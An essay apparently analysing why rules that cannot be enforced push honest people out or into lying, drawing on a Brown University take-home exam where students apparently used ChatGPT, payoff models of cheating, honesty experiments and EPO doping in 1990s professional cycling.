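# Unenforceable rules and the incentive to lie

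## What the argument says and the terms it uses

An unenforceable rule is one that people can break with almost no expected penalty, because whoever made it rarely detects or punishes breaches. Such rules exist in sport, taxation, medicine and education, and they depend largely on people policing themselves. Some critics argue that these rules not only fail but also cause harm, by pushing honest people out of an activity or turning them into liars, and that under some conditions it would work better to require people to disclose the conduct. The leading historical example is professional cycling in the 1990s, which banned the blood-boosting drug EPO but had no test for it. The current examples are bans on using AI.

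A take-home exam shows the problem on a small scale. In March 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave the 86 students in his mathematical economics course a closed-book midterm to do at home. He had never done this in his 34 years there, but a shooting on campus the previous December had left some students too shaken to sit in a classroom. Nobody could check whether students followed the closed-book rule. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that the class averaged 96, against 65 to 80 in earlier years, though Serrano had made the exam harder than usual. Forty students had perfect scores. When his graders gave ChatGPT the questions, it produced a convoluted proof for a problem that has a short one, and dozens of students' answers used the same reasoning. Serrano then announced that the final would be in person and that the midterm would count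 only if the two sets of marks were roughly similar. The class averaged 48 on the final.

Cheating may not explain the whole drop. Serrano had wanted to spare students the stress of a classroom exam, and that stress may account for part of it. But it can't explain why the same odd proof appeared in dozens of scripts that students had written at home weeks earlier.

### Bans, disclosure rules and open permission

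Serrano's rule was an outright ban. He could instead have set a disclosure rule, under which students may use ChatGPT but must say that they did, or given open permission, under which they may use whatever they like without mentioning it.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal? (2026)*, a mathematical model of platforms that host AI-generated content, states the difference more exactly. Under its disclosure rule, creators must label AI-made work truthfully, and the platform penalises a creator when its detector catches an unlabelled piece. Without the rule, creators don't have to label their work, and the platform labels whatever its detector flags and penalises no one. The detector in the model is better than chance but imperfect, which matters because a disclosure rule still needs some means of detection. The rule penalises people for hiding AI use instead of for the use itself, but a student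 who hides using ChatGPT is no easier to catch than one who breaks a ban on it. If disclosure has an advantage, it must be that people are more willing to admit to something they are allowed to do.

Serrano kept the ban but moved the final into a classroom, where a supervisor could see a breach. Princeton has done the same on a larger scale: its faculty voted in May 2026 to put proctors in every exam room, after 133 years of unsupervised exams under an honor code. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) covered both the proctors' return and the rise in cases. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) recommend this kind of structural change in *Talk is cheap*. They object to schemes, often described in traffic-light terms, that only tell students what they may do and lack the enforcement that real traffic lights have.

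### Three reasons a rule goes unenforced

A rule may go unenforced because nobody can see violations, because people can see them but cannot prove them, or because people can prove them but nobody punishes them.

Nobody can see what a student does alone at home with a phone, and supervision does not always help. Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026) describes smart glasses that can read an exam paper and project answers into the wearer's line of sight, leaving no screen to glance at and no notes to hide. Thomas Corbin, one of the researchers behind that work, acknowledges that wearable AI is neither widespread nor very capable yet, but he has little faith in current detection. "Most of the cases that we are seeing are just happenstance," he said in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic*, meaning that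 somebody happened to notice or somebody informed.

Forty perfect scores are strong evidence that students in a class cheated, but they don't prove that any one student did, since a good student might have earned one. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, when Serrano took his figures to Brown's administrators, they told him to report each case individually, which he thought ridiculous. The instruction is easier to defend from the university's side. Eaton, Kumar and colleagues point out in *AI smart glasses and the future of academic integrity* that universities' current misconduct procedures rely on observable behaviour and verifiable evidence. A distribution of marks does not identify anybody. Fortune (2025) reported the same difficulty from Fitzsimmons, an academic who had helped draft one university's AI guidelines. Teachers there had grown hesitant to point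 out violations for fear of accusing students unfairly, and students worried that they would have no way to prove their innocence if falsely accused.

Clear examples of conduct that people could prove and nobody punished are harder to find, though the United States under Prohibition comes close. *Prohibition and Law-Breaking* (1921), a reader's letter in The Spectator, quotes an American judicial officer: "The law is not enforced, and it cannot be." Anybody with the money, he wrote, could get a drink. His "cannot" could mean that the authorities lacked the will or that they lacked the means, so the case may be mixed.

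The argument about honest people and liars mainly concerns conduct that nobody can see, because a lie is useful only if someone might believe it. If everyone knows who sells alcohol illegally, a denial gains the seller little, and an honest competitor at least knows who is breaking the rule. If people can see a breach but cannot prove it, a denial may still succeed at a hearing, though it convinces few people outside. If the conduct leaves no trace, others cannot tell a false denial from a true one.

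A rule can move between these conditions. On the day of the midterm, Serrano had no way to detect cheating. After his graders compared the exams, he knew that many students had cheated but could not prove which ones.

### The expected penalty

Harsher punishment is a natural response, and *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) provides the standard way to think about whether it works. It treats offending as an economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and anything else that affects the choice, such as a person's legal income. If p is the chance that the authority catches a breach and F is the penalty when it does, the expected penalty is p × F.

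Suppose a university suspends students for a year if it catches them cheating, and a student would pay $40,000 to avoid suspension. If the university catches one breach in a thousand, the expected penalty is 0.001 × $40,000, which is $40. Leaving conscience aside for now, the student will cheat if the better grade is worth $500 to them. Now suppose the penalty is only a failed paper, which the same student would pay $2,000 to avoid, but the invigilator catches half of those who cheat. The expected penalty is then $1,000, and the student won't cheat.

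Becker's use of this product gives less support to critics of unenforceable rules. An offender who gains Y from the offence has an expected utility of p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U is the value they put on an outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, U is simply the amount, so the expression becomes Y − pF and only the product pF affects deterrence. An authority could then halve p, the chance of detection, and double F, the penalty, deterring just as many people while saving money on police. Becker concluded that with such offenders the cheapest policy sets p arbitrarily close to zero and F high enough to make up for it. In theory, a rule could therefore work well even if almost no offenders were caught.

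A larger penalty seems unlikely to rescue the take-home exam. To raise the expected penalty from $40 to $1,000 when the chance of punishment is one in a thousand, the university would need a penalty worth a million dollars to the student, and universities can't impose anything like that. If p is actually zero, no penalty is large enough. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and he cited estimates from state data on seven felonies that usually supported this view. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, so a small chance of a severe penalty deters them less than its expected value would suggest. In a university, a higher F may well also lower p, because teachers who already hold back for fear of accusing an innocent student have more to fear when the penalty is a ruined career.

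### Comply, leave, or break the rule and deny it

Someone who would gain by breaking a ban of this kind has three main options: comply, leave the activity, or break the rule and deny it. They could also break the rule and admit it, but under a ban that amounts to turning themselves in. A disclosure rule is meant to make admission worth choosing.

Students can be worse off for complying with a rule that others break. In *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, Sag examined each student's marks at Brown and identified three whose two scores were moderately close, as one would expect if they had done the midterm unaided. One of them would have had the worst midterm mark in the class if Serrano had not voided it. In a course that grades students against each other, that student would have received a lower grade because others broke the rule.

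Gioino reported that 27 students dropped the course after Serrano told the class what he had found. Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* breaks the number down into 18 who dropped and nine who skipped the final. Most of them were probably escaping enforcement, rather than leaving because they were honest and the course was corrupt. Twenty-two of the 27 had scored 100 on the midterm, and they left after Serrano announced that the final would be in person.

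Denial, the remaining response, adds a second wrong to the first. Most rules of this kind come with an attestation, a signed or spoken statement that one has complied, because the rule-maker has no other evidence. Brown's students had signed an honor code, and Serrano reminded them of it: "Sadly, that's the value of your signature." Reading a textbook or consulting a chatbot was wrong only because the exam forbade it, but deceiving a teacher about it is wrong by nearly anyone's standards, whatever the exam rules. So a student who might have done something harmless under a different rule does something harmful under this one.

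The timing of the signature makes some difference. A student who signs a code on joining a course makes a promise, which they may mean and later break under pressure, whereas a student who cheats and then signs the finished script is lying when they sign. Even without a signature, a student who hands in answers to a closed-book exam is telling the grader that they kept the book closed.

### Two claims, in a weak and a strong form

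The argument combines the claim that honest people leave with the claim that people who stay learn to lie. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The best-known ancestor of the claim about leaving is Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which considers markets where buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. Sellers can pass off bad cars as good, so the price falls to reflect the mixture and owners of good cars stop selling, until in his model the trade disappears altogether. "Dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market," he wrote, and he counted the lost honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of the cheated buyers' losses. An honest competitor in an exam or a race loses rank, while an honest seller gets a lower price, but neither can be rewarded for a quality that nobody can see. Akerlof's model does not cover the claim about lying, because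 his dishonest sellers are willing to cheat from the outset, whereas critics of unenforceable rules say that the rules make liars of people who would otherwise have been honest.

Corbin and his co-authors point to a further harm, which neither claim covers, to anyone who relies on the exam results. Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026) quotes them as writing that such a rule "produces an enforcement illusion". The university can keep talking as if its exam rooms were free of AI, without a reliable basis.

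In its weak form, the argument is that a ban drives some honest people to leave and some of those who stay to lie. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but it does little to settle whether a ban is worth having, since almost any rule has some such effect. In its strong form, the argument is that most honest people leave or lie, and so the ban does more harm than good. That conclusion also depends on how harmful the banned conduct is. A ban could turn most people into liars and still be worth having if it reduced something dangerous. The judicial officer in The Spectator thought nothing worse for a nation's morals than wholesale disregard for law, yet he conceded in the same letter that drunkenness had decreased a good deal. A ban that corrupts only a few people might still not be worth having if the conduct was harmless.

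The Brown case is decent evidence that most people in a group will break a rule that nobody can check. Of the 59 students who sat the final, only two came within 10 percent of their midterm score. But this was one class in an unusual term, and it doesn't show whether the ban made anyone dishonest, because nobody knows how many of the same students would have told the truth under a disclosure rule.

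An earlier case at Iowa State University had a different result. When the university moved its teaching online halfway through the spring of 2020, the psychologist Jason Chan expected unsupervised exams to lead to rampant cheating. *Researchers find little evidence of cheating with online, unsupervised exams (2023)* reports that individual scores were slightly higher than on the proctored exams but consistent with them, and students who had been getting Bs kept getting Bs. A little cheating by everybody could produce the same pattern, but cheating on the Brown scale would have bunched the scores near the top. The Iowa State students may have been more honest, or they may just have had less to gain, because ChatGPT was not released until more than two years later and a student who wanted to cheat needed a friend or a web page that had the answer.

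## The choice to comply, leave or lie

Writing down what each choice pays makes it easier to keep a person's honesty apart from what they stand to gain by cheating.

### What each choice pays

Suppose someone competes with others, in a graded course or a race, under a ban that the organisers can't check. Let V be what taking part is worth to this person when everyone keeps the rule. Taking part is worth less if rivals break it, because an honest student ranks lower in the class and an honest rider finishes further back. Let b be the loss to this person if all rivals break the rule. When a share s of them break it, the loss is b × s.

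A person who breaks the rule gains g but faces three costs: the expected penalty, p × F; the concealment cost, k, which is the effort, money or risk of hiding the conduct; and the lying cost, L, which is the strain that deceiving people puts on their conscience or self-image. L ranges from barely noticeable to unbearable, depending on the person. The person can instead leave the activity and take their outside option, O, which is whatever they could get elsewhere.

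| Choice | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Comply | V − b × s |
| Break the rule and deny it | V + g − b × s − p × F − k − L |
| Leave | O |

Rivals' cheating lowers the payoffs from complying and cheating by the same amount, b × s, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It affects only whether staying is worthwhile. Anyone who stays gets a higher payoff from breaking the rule when L is smaller than g − p × F − k.

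Take V = 50, g = 20, b = 30, p = 0.01, F = 100, k = 2 and O = 30, in arbitrary units. The expected penalty, pF, is 1, so breaking the rule beats complying for anyone whose lying cost is below 20 − 1 − 2 = 17. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold only to 16. To deter someone with no lying cost, the expected penalty would have to reach 18, so with F at 100 the organisers would have to catch 18 percent of breaches instead of 1 percent. At a 1 percent detection rate, nearly all compliance comes from people's reluctance to lie.

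### A hundred people under the same rule

Suppose 100 people face this rule and differ only in how averse they are to lying. At first, nobody in the field lies, so s is zero.

In a scrupulous group, whose lying costs are spread evenly from 0 to 40, the 42.5 percent with costs below 17 break the rule. The honest majority then get 50 − 30 × 0.425 = 37.25. That is less than the 50 they got when everyone was honest but more than the 30 they would get by leaving, so they stay.

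In a lax group of 100 people, whose lying costs run evenly from 0 to 20, 85 break the rule. The other 15 would get 50 − 30 × 0.85 = 24.5 by complying, so they leave and get 30. Everyone who remains is cheating, so s is 1 and breaking the rule gives 50 + 20 − 30 − 1 − 2 − L = 37 − L. That is more than 30 only for people with a lying cost below 7. The 50 people with costs between 7 and 17, who were willing to cheat while some of their rivals were honest, therefore leave too. The remaining 35 all break the rule.

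Most of the people who leave, 50 of the 65, had been cheating. The people who stay do not do well either. Even someone with no conscience ends up with 37, compared with 50 in a field where everyone keeps the rule.

Honest people get 50 − 30s, where s is the share who cheat. This falls to 30, what they would get by leaving, when s reaches two-thirds. Below that share, cheating makes honest people worse off but they stay, and above it they all leave at once. In real fields the change would be less abrupt because people's outside options differ, but there could still be a point past which each departure leads to more.

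This makes a small improvement in detection valuable if it comes early. Suppose the lax group's organisers catch 5 percent of breaches from the beginning. Only people with lying costs below 13 now gain by breaking the rule, so 65 percent break it, the honest get 30.5, and nobody leaves. If the organisers make the same improvement after the field has collapsed, the payoff to cheating drops to 33 − L and the field shrinks from 35 people to 15. No honest person comes back, because anyone who returned alone to a field of cheats would get only 20. Enough of them would have to return together to bring s below two-thirds.

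The scrupulous group has the same weakness. If it had started in a field where everybody cheated, only the 17.5 percent with lying costs below 7 would have stayed. Its better result is due partly to its members' conscience and partly to an honest start.

These numbers are invented, and others give different results. If b were 10, honest people would get at least 40 and would never leave, however many rivals cheated. In general, they stay whenever b is less than V − O. Students who need a course for their degree have a poor outside option, so most of them will probably accept a lower mark or start cheating too. Honest people are more likely to leave when cheats take most of the reward and a decent alternative is available.

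### The likeness to used cars

Akerlof's market for lemons unravels in a similar way. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If both could see the quality, every car could be sold, with an average gain of half a unit per car.

Because buyers can't see a car's quality, all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only people whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. That car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average quality falls to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no trade takes place and the potential gain of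 half a unit per car is lost.

In Akerlof's used-car market, the best cars leave first, which lowers the average quality of the rest. Similarly, the most honest people leave the lax group first, which raises s for those who still have some scruples. Akerlof's market vanishes, but the contest keeps 35 people who are still better off in it than out of it. A sport or course can therefore have a full start list and look healthy after everyone honest has left.

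People often compare the way cheaters drive out honest competitors to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good. Akerlof thought the analogy incomplete, because both sides can presumably tell bad money from good, whereas only the seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon. Like the car buyer, honest competitors may not know who is cheating, or even that anyone is. They will still leave if they keep losing and have something better to do.

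The paper gives little evidence that honest traders leave. Its figures come mostly from health insurance, where the bad risks are customers who know they are ill. In an American survey from 1956, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover but only 31 percent of those over 65, which Akerlof took as a sign that insurers feared attracting the sickest. He offers much less evidence about dishonest sellers, mainly details such as Indian housewives picking out stones deliberately mixed into the rice at the bazaar. His model shows how honest traders can come to leave, but evidence that they do so in any particular activity has to come from elsewhere.

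### How much lying costs people

Whether honest people leave depends heavily on how L varies across a population. Economists study this variation by paying people to report something only they can see.

Gächter and Schulz, in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, ran such an experiment with 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student sat in a cubicle, rolled a die twice in an opaque cup and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, adjusted for local purchasing power, and a 6 earned nothing. The students understood that nobody could verify their reports, so p was zero, and they had nothing to hide afterwards, so k was zero too. Only the lying cost could deter a student from falsely reporting a 5.

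Nobody can tell from this whether a particular student lied, but the average payment gives evidence of lying in the group. It would be 2.5 if everyone reported honestly and 5 if everyone claimed the most they could. Gächter and Schulz calculated that students who bend the rule by reporting the better of their two rolls would average 3.47. The actual average across the 23 countries was 3.32, and country averages ranged from 2.96 to 3.96.

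The same data give a rough count of honest people. Hardly anyone would lie to earn nothing, so a student who reports a 6 is almost certainly telling the truth. An honest student rolls a 6 one time in six, so the share of fully honest people is roughly six times the share of 6s. This estimate averaged 48.9 percent across countries and ranged from 4.3 to 87 percent. By similar reasoning from the number of 5s, about 16.2 percent claimed the maximum regardless of what they rolled. The remaining third or so seem to have lied a little, or only when they could use their rolls as an excuse.

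These results are not unusual. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies in economics, psychology and sociology and found that people "lie surprisingly little". Economists had assumed for decades that people will misreport private information whenever they benefit from it.

In the average country, 48.9 percent of people were honest. That is closer to the scrupulous group in the worked example, where 57.5 percent comply, than to the lax group, where 15 percent do. The tipping point in the example comes when a third comply. If 48.9 percent were honest and everybody else cheated, an honest competitor would get about 34.7 and would stay. But countries differed widely, with a standard deviation of 21.3 percentage points. In a country one standard deviation below the average, about 28 percent of people are honest, which in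 the example is few enough for honest competitors to leave.

That comparison takes the experiments at face value, but the stakes were only a few units of money, and no other student lost anything when one lied. People who will give up a small sum to stay honest may not give up a career. If the gain from cheating in the scrupulous group rises from 20 to 30, with everything else unchanged, 67.5 percent break the rule. The honest then get 29.75, and they leave. A group with ordinary consciences can behave like a lax one when enough is at stake. The error could also run the other way, since people may feel worse about a lie that takes a rival's place than about a lie about a die. The Brown midterm looks closer to the lax group, and a course grade is worth much more than the sums in the experiments.

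L may also depend on s. Gächter and Schulz built an index of how common rule-breaking was in each country, covering political fraud, tax evasion and corruption. They used figures from 2003, at least eight years before the experiments, so that the students could not have influenced them. Students in countries with more rule-breaking claimed more (3.53 on average, against 3.17 elsewhere), and fewer of them were fully honest, but the share who claimed the maximum was unrelated to the index. It seems that where rule-breaking is common, more people bend the rules, but outright cheats are about as frequent as elsewhere.

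Gächter and Schulz suggest that people judge how much dishonesty they can justify by how much they see around them. If so, each person who breaks a rule makes dishonesty slightly easier for the next person to justify. In the scrupulous group, if everybody's lying cost fell by 10, the effect would be the same as raising the gain to 30, and the honest would leave. But the evidence for this is a correlation between countries. A culture that values honesty could produce both cleaner institutions and more truthful students, and Gächter and Schulz describe their results as consistent with norms and institutions evolving together.

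### Doping as a game

The payoff model reduces competition to a fixed gain and a fixed loss. Game theorists who study doping have looked at competition more closely. In 1987, Gunnar Breivik was the first to describe doping as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if neither does.

In *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, Haugen (2023) gives Breivik this credit and restates his own version, first published in 2004. Two equally good athletes compete for a prize, a. A drug guarantees victory over a clean opponent, but a doper is exposed with probability r, and the cost of exposure is c. The payoffs for one athlete are as follows.

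| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay clean | a/2 | 0 |
| Dope | a − r × c | a/2 − r × c |

In both columns, doping adds a/2 − r × c to an athlete's payoff. If a is greater than 2 × r × c, both athletes dope and split the prize as they would have if neither had doped, but they also risk exposure. This is the payoff model above with V, g and b all equal to a/2, r × c as the expected penalty, and no concealment or lying cost. For a prize of 100, the expected penalty would have to reach 50 before either athlete stopped doping.

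Haugen says that c may include a bad conscience, but his formula multiplies c by r, so the athlete feels guilty only if exposed. His two athletes are also identical, so neither is more honest than the other, and neither can leave. The game therefore explains why everybody dopes, but it doesn't support the claim that honest people leave. That claim requires that people differ in how much they mind lying and have somewhere else to go.

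Scientific American's *The Doping Game* (2008) applied the same game to professional cycling and concluded that cheating was rational given the incentives. Its payoffs were illustrative, so support for that conclusion has to come from the cycling evidence.

The prisoner's dilemma also provides an argument for banning doping. In *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*, Chwang points out that each athlete would most like to be the only one allowed to dope, but would prefer a universal ban to universal permission. If many athletes dope, their absolute performance improves but their relative performance does not. He argues that sports bodies should respect this preference so long as the ban is enforceable.

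That condition matters a lot. In the worked example, everyone gets 50 under a ban that everyone obeys. Under open permission, people who use the drug get 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 and don't have to hide their use or fear a penalty. Under the unenforced ban in the lax group, those who remain get 37 − L. They would be better off with permission, though this calculation leaves out any harm the drug does to their health, which is often the reason for the ban.

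Haugen raises a different difficulty, which is that training has the same structure as doping. If the cost of training, C, replaces the expected penalty, both athletes train hard whenever a is greater than 2C, although they would split the prize the same way if neither trained. He argues that better coaches, diets and running shoes all work this way. If he is right, we can't ban something just because it is a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody wants to ban training. The case for a ban has to rest on something particular to the conduct, such as the harm it does.

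His condition also suggests that an unenforced ban will do the most damage in fields like top-level sport, where a few people earn a great deal and most earn almost nothing, so the prize easily exceeds twice the cost. In an ordinary competitive market, the prize is usually smaller than that because profits are thin, so fewer people would find it worth breaking a rule.

### Favourites, underdogs and large fields

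*The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) shows how the outcome changes when one athlete is better than the other. Doping in the model has a cost, which may be to health, in money, or simply a dislike of cheating. If the cost is low enough, both athletes dope, and if it is high enough, neither does. At costs in between, doping is worthwhile for the favourite only if the underdog dopes, and for the underdog only if the favourite does not. Neither knows whether the other has doped, and in equilibrium each dopes some of the time.

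Suppose the favourite wins 70 percent of the time when both athletes are clean, a doped athlete always beats a clean one, and doping costs 48 percent of what winning is worth. By Berentsen's formulas, the favourite dopes 55 percent of the time and the underdog 45 percent. The favourite then wins only about 65 percent of the time, despite doping more often. Neither athlete does better in any of the model's equilibria than they would if doping were impossible, which is part of Berentsen's case for anti-doping rules.

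In *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013) extended the game from two athletes to any number of equally good ones and found that the outcome depends on the prize structure. If the prize falls by the same amount from each place to the next, either everyone dopes or nobody does, because doping then lifts an athlete by the same average number of places (one, in a field of three) however many of the others dope.

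A winner-takes-all prize works differently. With three riders and a prize of 90, a rider who dopes while the others are clean raises their expected winnings from 30 to 90, a gain of 60. If one rival is already doping, the gain is 45, and if both are, it is 30. With an expected penalty of 40, it is an equilibrium for two riders to dope and the third to stay clean and win nothing. The third rider resembles the honest competitor who leaves, but stays clean because the expected penalty exceeds the gain from doping, not out of conscience. They would leave if they had any worthwhile outside option.

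With three riders, such mixed results are possible for any expected penalty between 30 and 60. With 100 riders and the same prize, the range is 0.9 to 89.1. Haugen and colleagues show that the range widens in general as the field grows, which makes the effect of a given penalty harder to predict. They advise caution about basing policy on two-player models, which seems right. The same caution applies to the worked example here, which assumes that the gain from cheating stays at 20 however many others cheat.

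Haugen and colleagues cite two findings on whether real athletes respond to these incentives. A study of thirteen athletic events supported the idea that fiercer competition leads to more doping. Work on athletes' motives found that dopers were mainly people who wanted to win at all costs, but some cared more about the sport itself than about results. Neither finding measures how many clean athletes left.

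### When penalties fall on the honest

Berentsen's model also allows for false positives, which limit how harsh a penalty can be. A clean athlete with little chance of winning gains little from competing, so even a small risk of a ruinous penalty from a false positive can make it better to stay at home. Suppose a clean underdog wins 10 percent of the time and the test wrongly accuses 10 percent of clean athletes. By Berentsen's formula, the underdog does better to stay at home if the penalty is more than about 1.7 times the value of winning. If the test wrongly accuses only 1 percent, the limit is about 10.8 times that value.

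The penalty needed to deter doping, by contrast, grows without limit as a test gets worse at telling dopers from clean athletes. When Berentsen was writing, tests could not distinguish manufactured EPO from the hormone the body makes. A sports body that combined such a test with a very heavy penalty might lose its weaker clean athletes before it deterred anyone from doping.

Berentsen also found that a uniform penalty can make an underdog dope more than they would with no testing. An underdog with no hope of beating the favourite has no reason to dope unless the authorities might disqualify the favourite. He proposed punishing athletes for doping only if they win. Weak athletes would then have less to fear from a false positive, and the authorities would need fewer tests.

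*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) presents a more recent model that separates people whom checks make honest from people whom checks drive away. In it, a lender scores applicants and can verify some of their claims. One applicant is a point short of acceptance. They could gain the point honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or fake it by inflating their income, at a cost of 0.3, or overstating their assets, at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 to them and detection is worth −1, so a faker who is caught ends up 2 worse off than if they had been accepted.

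When the lender checks 5 percent of claims, the risk of detection adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the cost of faking. Overstating assets then costs 0.3 in total, half the cost of the credential, so the applicant fakes. When the lender checks 40 percent, the risk adds 0.8. Overstating assets then costs 1.0 and inflating income costs 1.1, so the same applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20 percent, where overstating assets costs as much as earning the credential.

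The same applicant could look honest at one lender and dishonest at the other, although only the check rate differs. This is a reason not to read too much about character into the Brown scores, since a student who cheated at home, where nobody could check, might have studied for the same exam in a supervised room.

Checks lead an applicant to improve honestly only if some honest way of making up the point is worthwhile. If none is, the applicant will still fake at a 5 percent check rate, but will give up once the rate passes 40 percent, because faking is no longer worthwhile either. The lender sees the fakes disappear whether applicants improve or give up. The students who dropped Serrano's course may also have had no worthwhile way to stay, honest or dishonest. People can therefore leave because of deterrence or because of a lack of it, and counting departures doesn't show which.

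Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a lender can check too many claims. Their checks, like Berentsen's tests, wrongly flag some honest people. With a harsher lender, a detected faker loses 8 in total instead of 2. If the checks wrongly flag one honest applicant for every four fakers they would catch, faking is no longer worthwhile once the lender checks 10 percent of claims. Checking more than that deters no more faking and flags more honest applicants. At 50 percent, even fully qualified people stop applying.

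The best level of checking in the model is therefore the lowest one that makes faking unprofitable. A lender who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will discourage faking with severe penalties and few checks, the cheap policy that Becker described, while a social planner who counts that harm will check more and punish less. When applicants also differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best uniform check rate may deter those with the most to lose but not all of the others, so a little remaining fraud doesn't prove that the checks have failed.

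This is theory backed by simulations, with no data on real applicants, and it assumes that the lender announces a check rate and sticks to it. If the rate is secret, people respond to what they think it is. The model also leaves out aversion to lying, which is easy to add and which the die experiments suggest is a serious omission. An applicant who values not deceiving the lender at more than 0.3 will earn the credential even at the 5 percent rate, so the amount of checking a lender needs depends partly on who applies.

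## EPO in professional cycling, 1990 to 2001

For about ten years, professional cycling banned EPO but had almost no chance of catching users with a drug test. Riders who obeyed the ban had to compete against riders who didn't, with their careers at stake. If unenforceable rules drive out honest people or turn them into liars, they should have done so here.

### The drug and the missing test

Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone, produced mostly by the kidneys, that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Red cells carry oxygen to the muscles, so a rider with more of them can work harder before tiring. The usual measure of red cells is haematocrit, the percentage of the blood's volume that they take up. Drug companies developed a manufactured version of EPO in the 1980s to treat anaemia in patients with kidney disease, and endurance athletes soon began using it to improve their performance.

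Everybody's body makes EPO, so finding it in a rider's urine is not by itself good evidence of doping, as finding amphetamine would be. Alberdi-Garciandia and Santos-Concejero (2025), in *Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Effects on Well-Trained Athletes’ Endurance Performance*, explain that the injected and natural hormones are so alike that only very sensitive techniques can separate them. The injected hormone also disappears long before the extra red cells it produces, so a rider could stop injecting before a race and keep much of the benefit.

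The International Olympic Committee (IOC) put EPO on its banned list in 1990, and the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), which governs cycling, followed in 1991. The IOC did not announce a test until August 2000, just before the Sydney Olympics. The UCI first tested for EPO in April 2001, at the Tour of Flanders. Until then, the UCI's nearest substitute for a test was a rule, introduced in 1997 to protect riders' health, that barred anyone with a haematocrit above 50 percent from competing for 15 days.

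The UCI later appointed an independent commission to investigate how doping had taken hold. Marty, Nicholson and Haas concluded in *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (2015) that the lack of a test for EPO had made the ban impossible to enforce.

The ban on EPO was unenforceable partly because of the chemistry, and partly because the people responsible for enforcing it relied on someone with a reason not to develop a test. The IOC paid an Italian doctor, Francesco Conconi, to develop one, and according to Marty and colleagues he was supplying EPO to athletes at the same time, including some of cycling's stars. Sandro Donati writes in *Anti-doping; The Fraud Behind the Stage* (2000) that, as head of research at the Italian Olympic committee, he showed chemists a proposal from Conconi for a $150,000 project to detect EPO, and they told him it couldn't work. The Italian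 committee turned it down, but the head of the IOC's medical committee then granted the money. Conconi never produced a test. Prosecutors in Ferrara charged him with sporting fraud, but the trial took so long that the case lapsed in 2003 under the statute of limitations.

### How many riders used it

Marty and colleagues cite a 1994 report that estimated 60 to 80 percent of riders in Italian professional cycling used EPO. Some riders they interviewed put the figure above 90 percent for the whole field.

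The 1994 report appears to be Donati's, and his figures have a weak basis. By his own account, he spent four months talking to twelve key people in cycling, including riders, doctors and officials, promised them anonymity, and wrote 14 pages. Cyclingnews' *News for January 17, 1997* (1997), which summarised articles from the French sports paper L'Équipe, instead listed seven doctors and 21 riders as his sources and gave a figure of "maybe 80%". In both versions he sought out people who were likely to know about doping, which is a good way to find out how riders got the drug and who gave it to them, but not how many took it. He sent the report to the president of the Italian committee in February 1994, and nothing came of it until the press got hold of the story in October 1996. Cyclingnews' *News for November 2, 1996* (1996) reported the committee's denial that it had neglected the report.

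The figure of over 90 percent comes from riders' memories some 20 years later. Athletes who have used drugs tend to overestimate how many others do, and a former doper has a motive for saying that everybody did it. Marty and colleagues mention the tendency to overestimate, but think it would have been hard to overestimate drug use in this period.

Riders who spoke earlier gave similar accounts. Gilles Delion and Nicolas Aubier, two Frenchmen who had retired at the end of 1996, talked to L'Équipe a few months later. Delion said a team director had told him that nobody could be among the world's best 50 without EPO, and Aubier couldn't imagine a rider in the top 100 who took nothing. In The New York Times' *2 Ex-Teammates of Cycling Star Admit Drug Use* (2006), Stephen Swart, a New Zealander who had ridden for the American team Motorola, recalled signs of widespread drug use at the 1994 and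 1995 Tours de France. These men came from different teams and countries, and the two Frenchmen spoke when the sport was still denying the problem. Their accounts make it very likely that most top riders used EPO, but they don't establish a more precise share and provide little evidence about lower-ranked riders.

### How much it helped

People in cycling told the commission that EPO improved performance by 10 to 15 percent, and nobody it interviewed thought the drug had no effect. Marty and colleagues cite studies in which it raised VO2max, the maximum rate at which a person can use oxygen, by around 10 percent. But cyclists spend most of a race well below full effort, and VO2max doesn't translate directly into speed.

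*The clinical pharmacology of performance enhancement and doping detection in sports* (Heuberger, 2019) reprints a 2017 trial that tested EPO more carefully than most. Heuberger and his colleagues gave half of 48 well-trained male amateur cyclists weekly injections of EPO for eight weeks and the other half salt water, without telling them which. EPO raised the riders' average haematocrit to 50 percent. In a test that got harder until the rider gave up, the EPO group's VO2max was about 5 percent higher than the placebo group's, and its peak power was 352 watts, compared with 341.

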